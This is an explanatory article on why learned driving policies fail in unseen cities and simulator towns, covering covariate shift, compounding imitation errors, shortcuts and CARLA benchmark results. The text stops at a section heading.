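# How learned self-driving models generalise to unseen driving environments, and the role of road graphs

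## Learned driving policies and what counts as an unseen environment

A driving policy is a function that takes what a car observes and returns either a path for the next few seconds or a control action, such as a steering angle. A learned driving policy is a neural network that learned this function from recorded driving or simulator practice. Such policies often drive worse on road layouts and in traffic that were absent from their training. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that driverless services still expand one city at a time mainly because cities differ. One proposed remedy is to describe the road to the policy as a graph, in which points or pieces of lane are joined by links such as "leads to" and "left neighbour".

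Conventional self-driving software divides the work among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the learned alternative back to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. The modern reference point is PilotNet (2016), which steered a car on real roads using a front camera. These networks had no information about the destination, which determines whether the car should turn left or right at a junction, so researchers added a navigation command to the input. Many current systems are "end-to-end", meaning that training optimises every stage, from sensor input to plan, for the final driving behaviour, though many of them still represent lanes and other vehicles explicitly.

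### Inputs, outputs and training

A policy can receive the scene as camera images, as a grid seen from above, or as a list of objects and lanes. The list is compact. In the policy that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues train, it holds 2,984 numbers: six for the car itself, six for each of up to 63 other vehicles, and thirteen for each of up to 200 nearby pieces of road. A camera policy has to find the lanes itself, while a policy with list input gets them from a map or from separate perception software. Testing a policy with list input therefore measures its driving decisions but not perception.

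A learned driving policy usually outputs a path, which is a sequence of future positions, each with a heading. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. A controller converts the path into a sequence of control actions, the car carries out only the first, and the policy plans again from the car's new position.

Most learned policies start from behaviour cloning, which trains the network to copy recorded human or expert driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as an ordinary supervised problem. Given N recorded moments, each with an observation oᵢ and the expert's path or action yᵢ, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

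(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)),

where L measures how far the policy's output π_θ(oᵢ) lies from what the expert did. Recordings are plentiful, and Guan and colleagues still count imitation as the dominant source of training signal. But the observations come from competent drivers, so the data contain few examples of a car that has drifted off its line and has to recover.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a reward instead of a recording. The policy drives in a simulator, where it gains or loses points, and training raises its expected total. The reward can be simple. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy drive every vehicle in the simulation. Rowe and colleagues favour it because it produces dangerous encounters that human recordings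 rarely contain. It often needs billions of simulated steps, which is practical with list input but impractical for a large camera-based network. They therefore train a small teacher by self-play on lists, then train a camera policy to copy it. Self-play continually produces new traffic, but the roads still come from whatever maps the researchers load into the simulator.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

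Suppose a policy plans a left turn slightly too wide. In an open-loop test, the tester compares the planned path with a recording of a human drive and then discards it, so the next observation still comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the real or simulated car follows the plan, so the policy next has to plan from a position slightly off course.

The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran six published driving models through turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. Four of the models also have scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that grades a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, where 86–95% of their turn plans succeed. In closed loop, the six models pass 36% of the turns on average, even though the pass rule is more lenient. Gao and colleagues explain that NAVSIM tests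 only positions on or near the human drive, so a model's own errors never carry it anywhere else. In closed loop, even a 4° rotation of the car at the entry to the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

Distance from the recorded path is a particularly weak guide to closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, ranked seven planners by this distance and by their closed-loop driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. The planner with the smallest distance, UniAD, had the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, in the expected direction but far from significant, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link. NAVSIM's own score, which is based on collisions, leaving the road and lack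 of progress, predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Such an open-loop score can apparently rank planners roughly correctly and still overstate how well any of them handles turns.

In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, learned planners did best in open loop, while planners with hand-written rules did best in closed loop, where a drive can develop into a situation absent from the training data. Part of the rule-based planners' lead may be due to the simulated traffic, which followed similar rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found on the same benchmark that open-loop success comes partly at the expense of closed-loop driving.

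Five measures recur in research on unseen roads:

- Success rate is the share of closed-loop drives in which the car reaches its goal in time. Some benchmarks count only drives without any infraction, whereas the formula that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues use asks only that the car come close enough to the goal.
- Collision rate is the share of drives, or of planned paths in an open-loop test, in which the car hits something.
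- L2 error is the average straight-line distance between the planned positions and the recorded positions at the same moments.
- The Waymo sim-agent realism score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as speeds, gaps to other vehicles and distances from the road edge in simulated drives come closer to those of human drivers. It does not allow comparisons between cities: replayed human drives score 0.831 in Boston and 0.858 in Singapore.
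- Mean average precision for maps grades a predicted map and not the driving. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

### Degrees of "unseen"

NOMAD, a method for adapting policies to new cities, includes a usable definition of an environment. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues treat a city C as a pair of distributions, C = (M, Ξ). A draw from M gives a map segment, with its road layout and direction of traffic. A draw from Ξ for that map segment gives a traffic scene: the number of vehicles and their starting positions, starting speeds and destinations. A typical draw in their Singapore test scenes has about 10 kilometres of lane, 20 pedestrian crossings and three vehicles. A draw doesn't include how other drivers behave, but for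 grading environments it makes sense to count local habits, such as who yields to whom, as part of the traffic.

A new route in a known town is the mildest case. Both distributions stay the same, and the policy drives the same streets in a different order with different vehicles on them. A new district of the same town has new map segments, but its lane widths, junction types and signs may be largely the same. In a new city, both distributions can change.

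*Localization Is All You Evaluate* supplies the usual terms. Near extrapolation means testing at new locations in the same cities as the training data, and far extrapolation means testing in cities with no training data. A study's label alone may not show which test it ran. The paper's own "far" split of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, includes one part of Singapore in the training data and tests on two other parts, so it doesn't meet the strict definition because the test covers new districts but no new city.

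Driving on the other side of the road seems to explain only a small part of the drop in a policy's success between Boston and Singapore. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a policy by behaviour cloning in Boston, and it reached its goal in 55.8% of Boston scenes and 42.3% of Singapore scenes. When they mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, as in Boston, success rose only to 44.0%. A policy trained in Singapore succeeded in 36.7% of Boston scenes, and in 38.2% once they had mirrored the Boston map. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, one-north, so the figures may not hold for the whole city.

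New weather, new sensors and rare events are separate problems, though they often come with a new city. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies such changes by the part of the driving problem they alter. A new location changes the situations in which drives begin. Weather, light and a new camera change what the car observes. A different road surface changes how the car responds to its controls. A rare event on a familiar road, such as a pedestrian running across a motorway, is an unlikely outcome of the traffic on a known map.

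In practice, these changes occur together. A move from Boston to Singapore changes the light, vegetation, signs and road layout. If a camera policy scores lower after the move, the score alone can't show which change was responsible. Tests with list input come closer to isolating the effects of the road and its traffic.

### Two hard cases

If a road authority repaints the lanes at a junction that appears many times in the training data, a split of the data by location would still treat the junction as familiar, because its coordinates have not changed. Under the definition above it is a new map segment, because the lanes are part of the map. This classification is more useful because camera-based models can learn to recognise a place and recall its layout. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* shows a model that drew a side road none of its cameras could see, after training on data that overlapped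 with the test locations. A driving policy that relied on such recall might follow the old lanes at the repainted junction and do worse there than at a junction that was not in its training data. This is an inference, since the paper tests map prediction and not driving.

The reverse case is a city that supplied no training data but whose junctions all resemble those in the training cities. A test there is far extrapolation geographically, but the city's distribution over maps hardly differs from that of the training cities, so a good result shows little about how the policy would handle a strange layout. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" for tests whose exact conditions are new but fall within the training range.

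An environment can be "unseen" in two senses. It is held out if the training data includes nothing from it, which researchers can check in their records. It may also show distribution shift, meaning that its maps and traffic differ from the training data, and researchers have to measure how much. A held-out city that closely resembles the training cities has little shift. Evidence that a policy can handle new layouts has to come from places that are both held out and different from the training data.

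Training a classifier to tell two sets of scenes apart is one way to measure how much they differ. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained classifiers on nine traffic features, such as density and speed, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score was 0.501 for two random samples of recorded Singapore scenes and 0.993 for computer-generated scenes against recorded ones. The same method could compare two cities if features for lane width and junction shape were added.

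### Transfer, the gap and permission to drive

Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in a new environment without further training there, as with the Boston policy in Singapore. Developers can still tune a policy in other ways, such as selecting a model by its score in the new environment. Gao and colleagues note that this may have happened with two models that have zero-shot results on HUGSIM, one of their three simulators, though neither was trained on its scenes.

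The generalisation gap is a policy's score in familiar environments minus its score in held-out ones. For the Boston policy, the gap in success rate is 13.5 percentage points. A bad policy can have a small gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of scenes, which can be checked using a policy trained in the held-out environment. The Singapore policy succeeded in 55.5% of Singapore scenes, almost the same as the Boston policy's rate in Boston, so the Singapore scenes do not seem harder in themselves. The gap alone does not show that both of these rates are low, so the raw scores should be reported with it.

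A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system has approval to drive, such as particular streets or types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Whether an environment is inside this domain is separate from whether it is unseen. A newly built street in a permitted district can be inside the domain even though it is unseen, while a familiar motorway can be outside the domain when it snows.

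## Why a policy trained in one place fails in another

At least four faults can produce a generalisation gap, and the size of the gap doesn't show which ones caused it. The new place may present inputs that were rare or absent in training. It may require a different action in a situation that looks the same. Small errors may compound once the policy controls the car. The policy may also have learned a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicted the expert's action only in the training places. Several of these faults often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave another untouched, so choosing a remedy depends on knowing which faults caused the gap.

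### Unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a policy learned to drive in a town of right-angled crossroads and then reaches a junction where five roads meet at odd angles. A competent driver would still keep to the lane, give way and take the correct exit. But the network was trained only on inputs from the town, so training did not constrain its output at this junction. Statisticians call this covariate shift, when the distribution of the inputs x changes but the correct action y for a given x does not.

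*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) measured how a planner performs when a whole town is missing from its training data. The planner drives in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, and learns by copying PDM-Lite, a rule-based program. The simulator gives it the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and obstacles, along with a simple overhead drawing of the road, so poor perception cannot explain its mistakes. On long test routes through Town13, it reached a driving score of 28.6, compared with 61.6 for PDM-Lite. Without Town13 in the training data, its score fell to 13.4. PDM-Lite supplied the demonstrations in every town, so the driving rules were the same throughout. However, part of the fall may be due to less varied training data, because Town13 made up almost 40% of the original data and the researchers replaced it with repeats of the rest.

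The score of TF++, a sensor-based planner, fell by a similar proportion, from 4.94 to 2.12, when it was trained without Town13. In this comparison, perfect perception was associated with much higher scores but not with a much smaller proportional loss.

Models trained on recorded traffic also do worse on unfamiliar datasets. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) built *UniTraj*, which puts several datasets in one format, to train and test models that predict the paths of other vehicles. Each model proposes six paths for the next six seconds and gives each a probability. The error is the distance in metres between the end of the closest path and the vehicle's true position, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that path a low probability. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, the MTR model had an error of 2.08 after training on that dataset, 3.63 after training on Waymo's and 4.50 after training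 on nuScenes. These are open-loop tests of prediction, so they show only that the models predict unfamiliar traffic less accurately, and a planner might still work despite some of the errors.

Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from manoeuvres that are rare in the training data. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes together instead of nuScenes alone, its error in nuScenes fell from 8.13 to 2.98 on right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. Dataset size does not fully explain how well models transfer. When each training set was limited to 30,000 samples, a smaller model called AutoBot still had its lowest average error across the three test sets after training on Waymo (3.89, against 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes). Waymo's recordings contain about twice as many turns as the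 other two datasets.

### A different right action

A policy can fail in a new city even when its inputs are ordinary, because local customs and rules change the right action. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic, and the oncoming drivers allow it. A policy trained in another city would encounter a familiar junction, a green light and a car waiting opposite, and would accelerate towards the turning car. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses this "Pittsburgh left" as an example, along with right turns on red, which New York City bans and San Francisco allows. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that announced the nuPlan dataset, also lists Pittsburgh's order of precedence for left turns among the challenges of its four cities, along with double parking in Boston and left-hand traffic in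 Singapore.

Training on data from both cities does not resolve such a conflict if the policy cannot distinguish the cities. The examples then contradict each other, and the output with the lowest average error may be a compromise that is wrong in both places.

Whether a difference is a new input or a new correct action depends on what the policy observes. If a policy receives only a picture of an empty road, moving from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left changes the correct action. If the input includes the direction of each lane, "use the lanes that run your way" is correct in both countries. Missing information can create the same conflict within one simulator. On some rural roads in CARLA, PDM-Lite accounted for a fence along the right-hand side when it made room for oncoming vehicles. PlanT 2.0, whose input did not include fences, repeatedly collided with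 them.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much location helps by training camera policies on 245,000 samples from ten American cities and Singapore. Without location, the policy's path was on average 1.16 metres from the human driver's over 2.5 seconds. Attaching a city label to the input reduced this distance to 1.14 metres, while a module that adjusts the image features for each city reduced it to 1.09, or 1.05 with two further changes to the training objective. The researchers also added left-hand traffic and town-specific driving behaviour to CARLA, where their full method had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner without location.

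Local conventions may explain only part of these gains. A city label also indicates which company recorded the scene and which cameras it used, and the older planner in the CARLA test had a different architecture. All eleven cities were also in the training data, and a policy that learned a separate adjustment for each one would have no adjustment for a new city.

Other drivers' habits also differ between cities. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, to recorded traffic in each of the four nuPlan cities, searching for the settings that kept simulated vehicles closest to the recorded ones.

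| City | Minimum gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These settings are approximate. Each set describes a whole city, and drivers in Las Vegas can brake harder than 0.5 m/s². Behaviour also varied within cities. When the researchers grouped individual recordings by their fitted settings, planning worked best with sixteen groups, although there were only four cities.

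Differences in local driving habits do not always cause failures. Vasudevan and colleagues built a planner, AdaptiveDriver, that searches for a route through the lanes, generates candidate plans by rule and tests them in a small internal simulation. A network sets the behaviour of the other vehicles in that simulation from their last two seconds of movement. When the researchers left one city at a time out of the network's training, the closed-loop score in that city fell by between 0.04 points (Las Vegas) and 0.40 points (Pittsburgh) out of 100. With every city in training, the scores already ranged from 92.4 in Pittsburgh to 97.3 in Las Vegas, so the difficulty of the city mattered far more than its absence from training. However, a fully learned policy could lose much more, because AdaptiveDriver relies mostly on rules and the two seconds of movement partly reveal local habits to its network.

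Feng and colleagues' test across nuPlan cities shows how hard it is to separate new roads from new conventions. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city at a time and measured the same prediction error as before:

| Training city | Error in Pittsburgh | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

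The Singapore model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues attributed to left-hand traffic. But compared with a locally trained model, the Boston model lost more in Pittsburgh (1.7), where traffic keeps right, than in Singapore (1.3). This fits the earlier finding that mirroring Singapore's map barely improved a Boston driving policy.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) found a pattern closer to what we would expect from differences in driving side. It briefly trained a planner further on three nuPlan cities, then tested it in the fourth. The benefit carried over almost in full to Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partly to Singapore. Training on three cities may have covered road layouts that a single city lacks, which would make the difference in driving side more visible. Singapore also differs from the American cities in other ways, so neither study isolates the effect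 of traffic rules.

### Errors that compound

In closed loop, a small mistake can take the car to a position rare in the demonstrations, where the policy is more likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert it imitates can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Divide a drive into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of the cloned policy and J(π\*) that of the expert. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that arise when the expert drives. Then

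J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert's driving produces. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate in the expert's situations at that step. After the mistake, the demonstrations guarantee nothing. In the worst case every step from then on costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, and there are at most T such steps. Adding up over the whole drive gives

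extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ × T = Tε × T = T²ε,

because the rates εₜ have an average of ε and therefore a sum of Tε.

The nuPlan scenes that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues use last nine seconds at ten steps a second, so T is 90 and T² is 8,100. If a policy's error per step is 0.001 where it was trained, the bound on its extra cost is 8.1, out of a possible 90. If the error rises to 0.01 in a new town, the bound rises to 81, nine-tenths of the maximum. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a scene rises from about 9% to about 60%.

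The loop also operates where the policy was trained, so it does not by itself explain why the policy does worse in a new place. It compounds any increase in the error per step, which could come from an unfamiliar junction, a changed rule or a learned shortcut that no longer works.

The bound describes the worst case, which some artificial problems reach, but most mistakes on the road don't ruin the rest of the drive. Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound, uTε, where u is the largest penalty that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small for a slight drift within the lane, which a good driver soon corrects, and large for entering a motorway in the wrong direction. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With u = 1, error rates of 0.001 and 0.01 add total penalties of at most 0.09 and 0.9.

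What the demonstrations cover also matters. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three cases. In the easiest, the network can reproduce the expert exactly, so enough data brings ε to zero and no error is left to compound. In the hardest, the network cannot do this and drifts into situations the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the expert. In the middle case, the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally. If the policy meets none of them more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most TCuε. The paper found that common research benchmarks belong to the easiest case, where plain behaviour cloning does well, so good results on them are poor evidence that compounding is harmless on the road.

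The quadratic bound also fits steering imperfectly, because it counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake, and a predicted steering angle almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that for such actions, the error in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. For stable systems, the result applies to policies that smoothly turn each observation into one action, with at most some fixed random noise. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can ordinary cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

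PlanT 2.0 had trouble in situations missing from its demonstrations. PDM-Lite, the driver that produced them, changes lanes around an obstacle in nearly the same way every time. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car closer to the obstacle, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. After a collision it often kept accelerating and hit something else, because the data contained only successful drives. Training included slightly shifted and rotated starting positions to teach recovery, but these did not cover such cases.

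### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an input that predicts the expert's action in the training data without being the reason for it. An open-loop test on other recordings from the same places usually won't detect that a policy relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut still predicts the expert's action there.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gave the classic account in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They imagine two policies trained on the same drives. One has the dashboard in view, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other does not. The first can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the brakes are on. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification: the policy has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause.

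They support the idea with an earlier study in the video game GTA V, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's past path. The policy with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and covering little more than half the distance. Past movement reveals the previous action, and repeating that action is usually a good guess at the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this "copycat problem" as a widespread form of causal confusion.

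Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They point out that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe all the variables involved, so no hidden cause is at work. Their example is a car that has learned to brake whenever it was braking a moment earlier. If it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. In their view, the policy fails because its errors compound, and relying on its own previous action makes this worse. Plain cloning would succeed given unlimited data that covered every situation and a network able to copy the expert. No real dataset has that coverage, so the disagreement affects the choice of remedy more than the prediction for a new city.

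The brake light would also mislead a policy on the roads where it was trained. PlanT 2.0 gives clearer examples of cues that hold only in particular scenes, because researchers can edit the objects in its input one at a time. Roadworks in CARLA always consist of a warning sign with cones behind it in the car's lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road, and the planner still swerved as if they were in its way. When the researchers removed only the cones, the planner failed to react to the sign in its path.

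The planner also treated the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when there is a gap in the oncoming traffic, so a car at an angle in the training data nearly always has room to continue. The researchers rotated the car in four scenes where it should have waited for oncoming traffic. When the rotation reached about 10–15°, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

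In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the self-driving car. The planner had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and slow down before anything moved. But the simulator uses the approaching car's speed to decide when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delayed it and created a situation absent from the demonstrations. The planner selected a speed of 36 km/h less than 6 metres from the parked car and hit it. Giving the planner its own speed as an extra input, which should have helped it brake, made the driving worse in preliminary trials. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion.

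These shortcuts come from a simulator with repetitive scenes and an expert with rigid habits, so a policy trained on recordings of human driving may learn fewer of them. The experiments don't show how much of the loss in Town13 came from shortcuts and how much from unfamiliar roads.

### Telling the causes apart

The type of failure does not identify its cause. Most of the failures that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues report involve leaving the road or running out of time, and any of the four causes could lead to either. An experimenter has to change one factor at a time to find out which cause is responsible.

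An experimenter can test for compounding error by starting the car slightly off its intended path on a familiar road and checking whether it returns, or by lengthening the drive and checking whether the error per step rises. Low open-loop error with poor closed-loop driving is less decisive evidence, because it can also be a sign of causal confusion (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*).

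The usual remedy for compounding error is to train the policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, the policy drives, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. This can reduce the extra cost to roughly uTε. Humans find it hard to label split-second situations, but a rule-based expert can do it in a simulator, and reinforcement learning needs no labels. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two other remedies: committing to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that deliberately explore beyond the expert's usual path.

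An experimenter can distinguish changed rules from unfamiliar inputs by comparing human drivers instead of policies. This requires pairs of scenes, one from each city, that give the policy nearly identical inputs. If the local drivers consistently act differently in the two scenes, the right action has changed. If they act alike, and the policy fails mainly in scenes with no close match in its training data, unfamiliar inputs are the more likely cause. In a simulator, the experimenter can also change a rule without changing the roads.

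Where driving rules differ, a policy needs information about the new place, such as its written rules or recordings of local driving. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) tested a language-model planner trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes, which made smaller errors in Boston when given written guidelines for local driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues object that traffic codes leave out much of the driving behaviour that depends on the shape of the road.

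Training on more varied roads can help a policy handle unfamiliar inputs, as can describing the road in a way that makes new places resemble old ones. A road graph is meant to provide such a description. It represents a five-way junction, for example, as a new arrangement of familiar lane pieces and links. The graph can also record the direction of each lane, but a link such as "leads to" does not record which driver goes first in Pittsburgh.

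An experimenter can expose a shortcut by changing the suspected cue while keeping the real reason for the action, or by changing the reason while keeping the cue. This is easy with object lists and harder with camera images. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) applies this kind of counterfactual test to six released driving policies, using scenes from Boston and Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. Its nuScenes images are outside the training distribution of four of the policies but not the other two, which allows a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Simulator benchmarks such as Fail2Drive instead stage situations that were absent from training.

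The remedy for a shortcut is to vary the data so that the cue no longer coincides with the expert's action, or to remove the cue. For PlanT 2.0, varying the data would mean training on roadworks of many kinds in many positions, with an expert whose manoeuvres vary. De Haan and colleagues train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs, then choose the subset by trial drives or by asking the expert about the situations where the candidates disagree most. Pfrommer and colleagues control the car's starting state to find inputs they can hide, and they do this without consulting the expert. Cleaner inputs alone are not enough, since PlanT 2.0 had exact object positions and still reacted to the cones.

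## Simulator tests in towns and situations absent from training

In a simulator, researchers can keep a town, a kind of weather or a type of traffic event out of training and then test the policy on it without risk to anyone. Most such research uses the open-source simulator CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). The tests differ in what is new to the policy, and few isolate the effect of unfamiliar roads.

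### Town 1 and Town 2

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained driving systems in Town 1, which has 2.9 kilometres of road, and tested them in Town 2, which has 1.4 kilometres. For each drive they chose a starting point and a destination. A route planner searched the road network and gave the system only a direction at each junction: left, right or straight on. At every step the simulator rendered the car's camera view, the system set the steering, throttle and brake, and the simulator moved the car and the other traffic. A drive succeeded if the car arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end the drive, and the car could ignore traffic lights.

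The researchers trained in four kinds of weather and kept two others for testing. They compared behaviour cloning from 14 hours of human driving, reinforcement learning, and a conventional pipeline with a learned perception network and hand-written planning rules. On the hardest task, a full route among cars and pedestrians, the success rates were:

| System | Town 1, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 2, new weather |
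|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Behaviour cloning | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Even the first column measures driving on new routes, because the starting points and destinations differed from those in training. New weather made almost no difference to the cloned policy, but the new town more than halved its success rate. The rate fell even though the routes were shorter, averaging 360 metres in Town 2, the new town, and 770 metres in Town 1. The cloned policy strayed into the oncoming lane once every 33.4 kilometres in Town 1 and once every 1.1 kilometres in Town 2. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference between new weather and a new town to the training, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town.

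The roads of Town 2, however, were much like those of Town 1. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Town 1 as having only one-lane roads and T-junctions, and Town 2 as a smaller version of it with different textures. The conventional pipeline's results also suggest that appearance mattered most. Its planning rules were the same in both towns, yet its performance dropped more than the cloned policy's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues traced this to the perception network, which had learned from images of the training town and often could not find the road. The 2017 gap was therefore probably due more to unfamiliar buildings and surfaces than to unfamiliar layouts.

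### NoCrash

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, kept the same two towns and six kinds of weather but made the test stricter. In their benchmark, NoCrash, any collision above a set force ends the drive as a failure. The policy drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The test town and weather are new to the policy, but the three traffic levels also apply in the training town, so heavier traffic adds difficulty but not unfamiliarity.

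Their best policy, CILRS, was a behaviour-cloning network that also learned to predict the car's speed from the image. On empty streets it completed 97% of drives in the training town and weather, and 90% in the new town and weather. The rate fell from 83% to 56% in regular traffic and from 42% to 24% in dense traffic. An older cloned policy had fallen from 79% to 24% on empty streets, so a better network had removed most of the gap there, but the gap in traffic was still large.

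More data from the same town did not close the gap. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving from that town, and the 10-hour version did best in most conditions. With more data, a larger share of drives failed because the car stopped and never started again. They attribute this to causal confusion, since a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary at the next moment.

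### The CARLA leaderboards

Researchers can tune their policies to a public test town even without training in it. The CARLA leaderboard, a public competition, avoids this by running teams' code on secret routes on its server. *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025) reports that two of CARLA's maps, Towns 8 and 9, are reserved for the leaderboard and are not public. A policy tested on either map faces new roads as well as new routes.

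Version 2.0 added harder events, such as obstacles in the lane, merging traffic and emergency vehicles. CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* lists 90 public routes for training, totalling 781 kilometres, and 20 for validation, averaging about 12 kilometres each. The routes used for official scores remain secret, but the types of event are public, so only the exact situations are new at test time.

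Many researchers report results on the validation map, Town 13, instead of the secret routes, but some policies have been trained on that map. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, added 194,000 frames from Town 13 to the training data for their final leaderboard entries. This makes sense when the final test is elsewhere, but results on Town 13 are then no longer evidence of transfer to an unseen town. Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues (2024), in *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, list training on validation towns as an error they often find in published comparisons.

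Leaderboard scores also depend heavily on route length, because the penalties for infractions multiply. Suppose each infraction halves the score and the car commits one in every tenth of the route. After two-tenths of the route it has 20 × 0.5² = 5 points, but if it finishes it has 100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1. Teams noticed that they could score higher by stopping early, so in March 2025 CARLA replaced this compounding penalty with one that grows linearly. *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (2024) reports that the winner of the 2024 competition among policies without a map scored only 6.9 under the old formula. A low score on such routes doesn't necessarily mean that the policy fails in most of the situations it meets.

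### Bench2Drive

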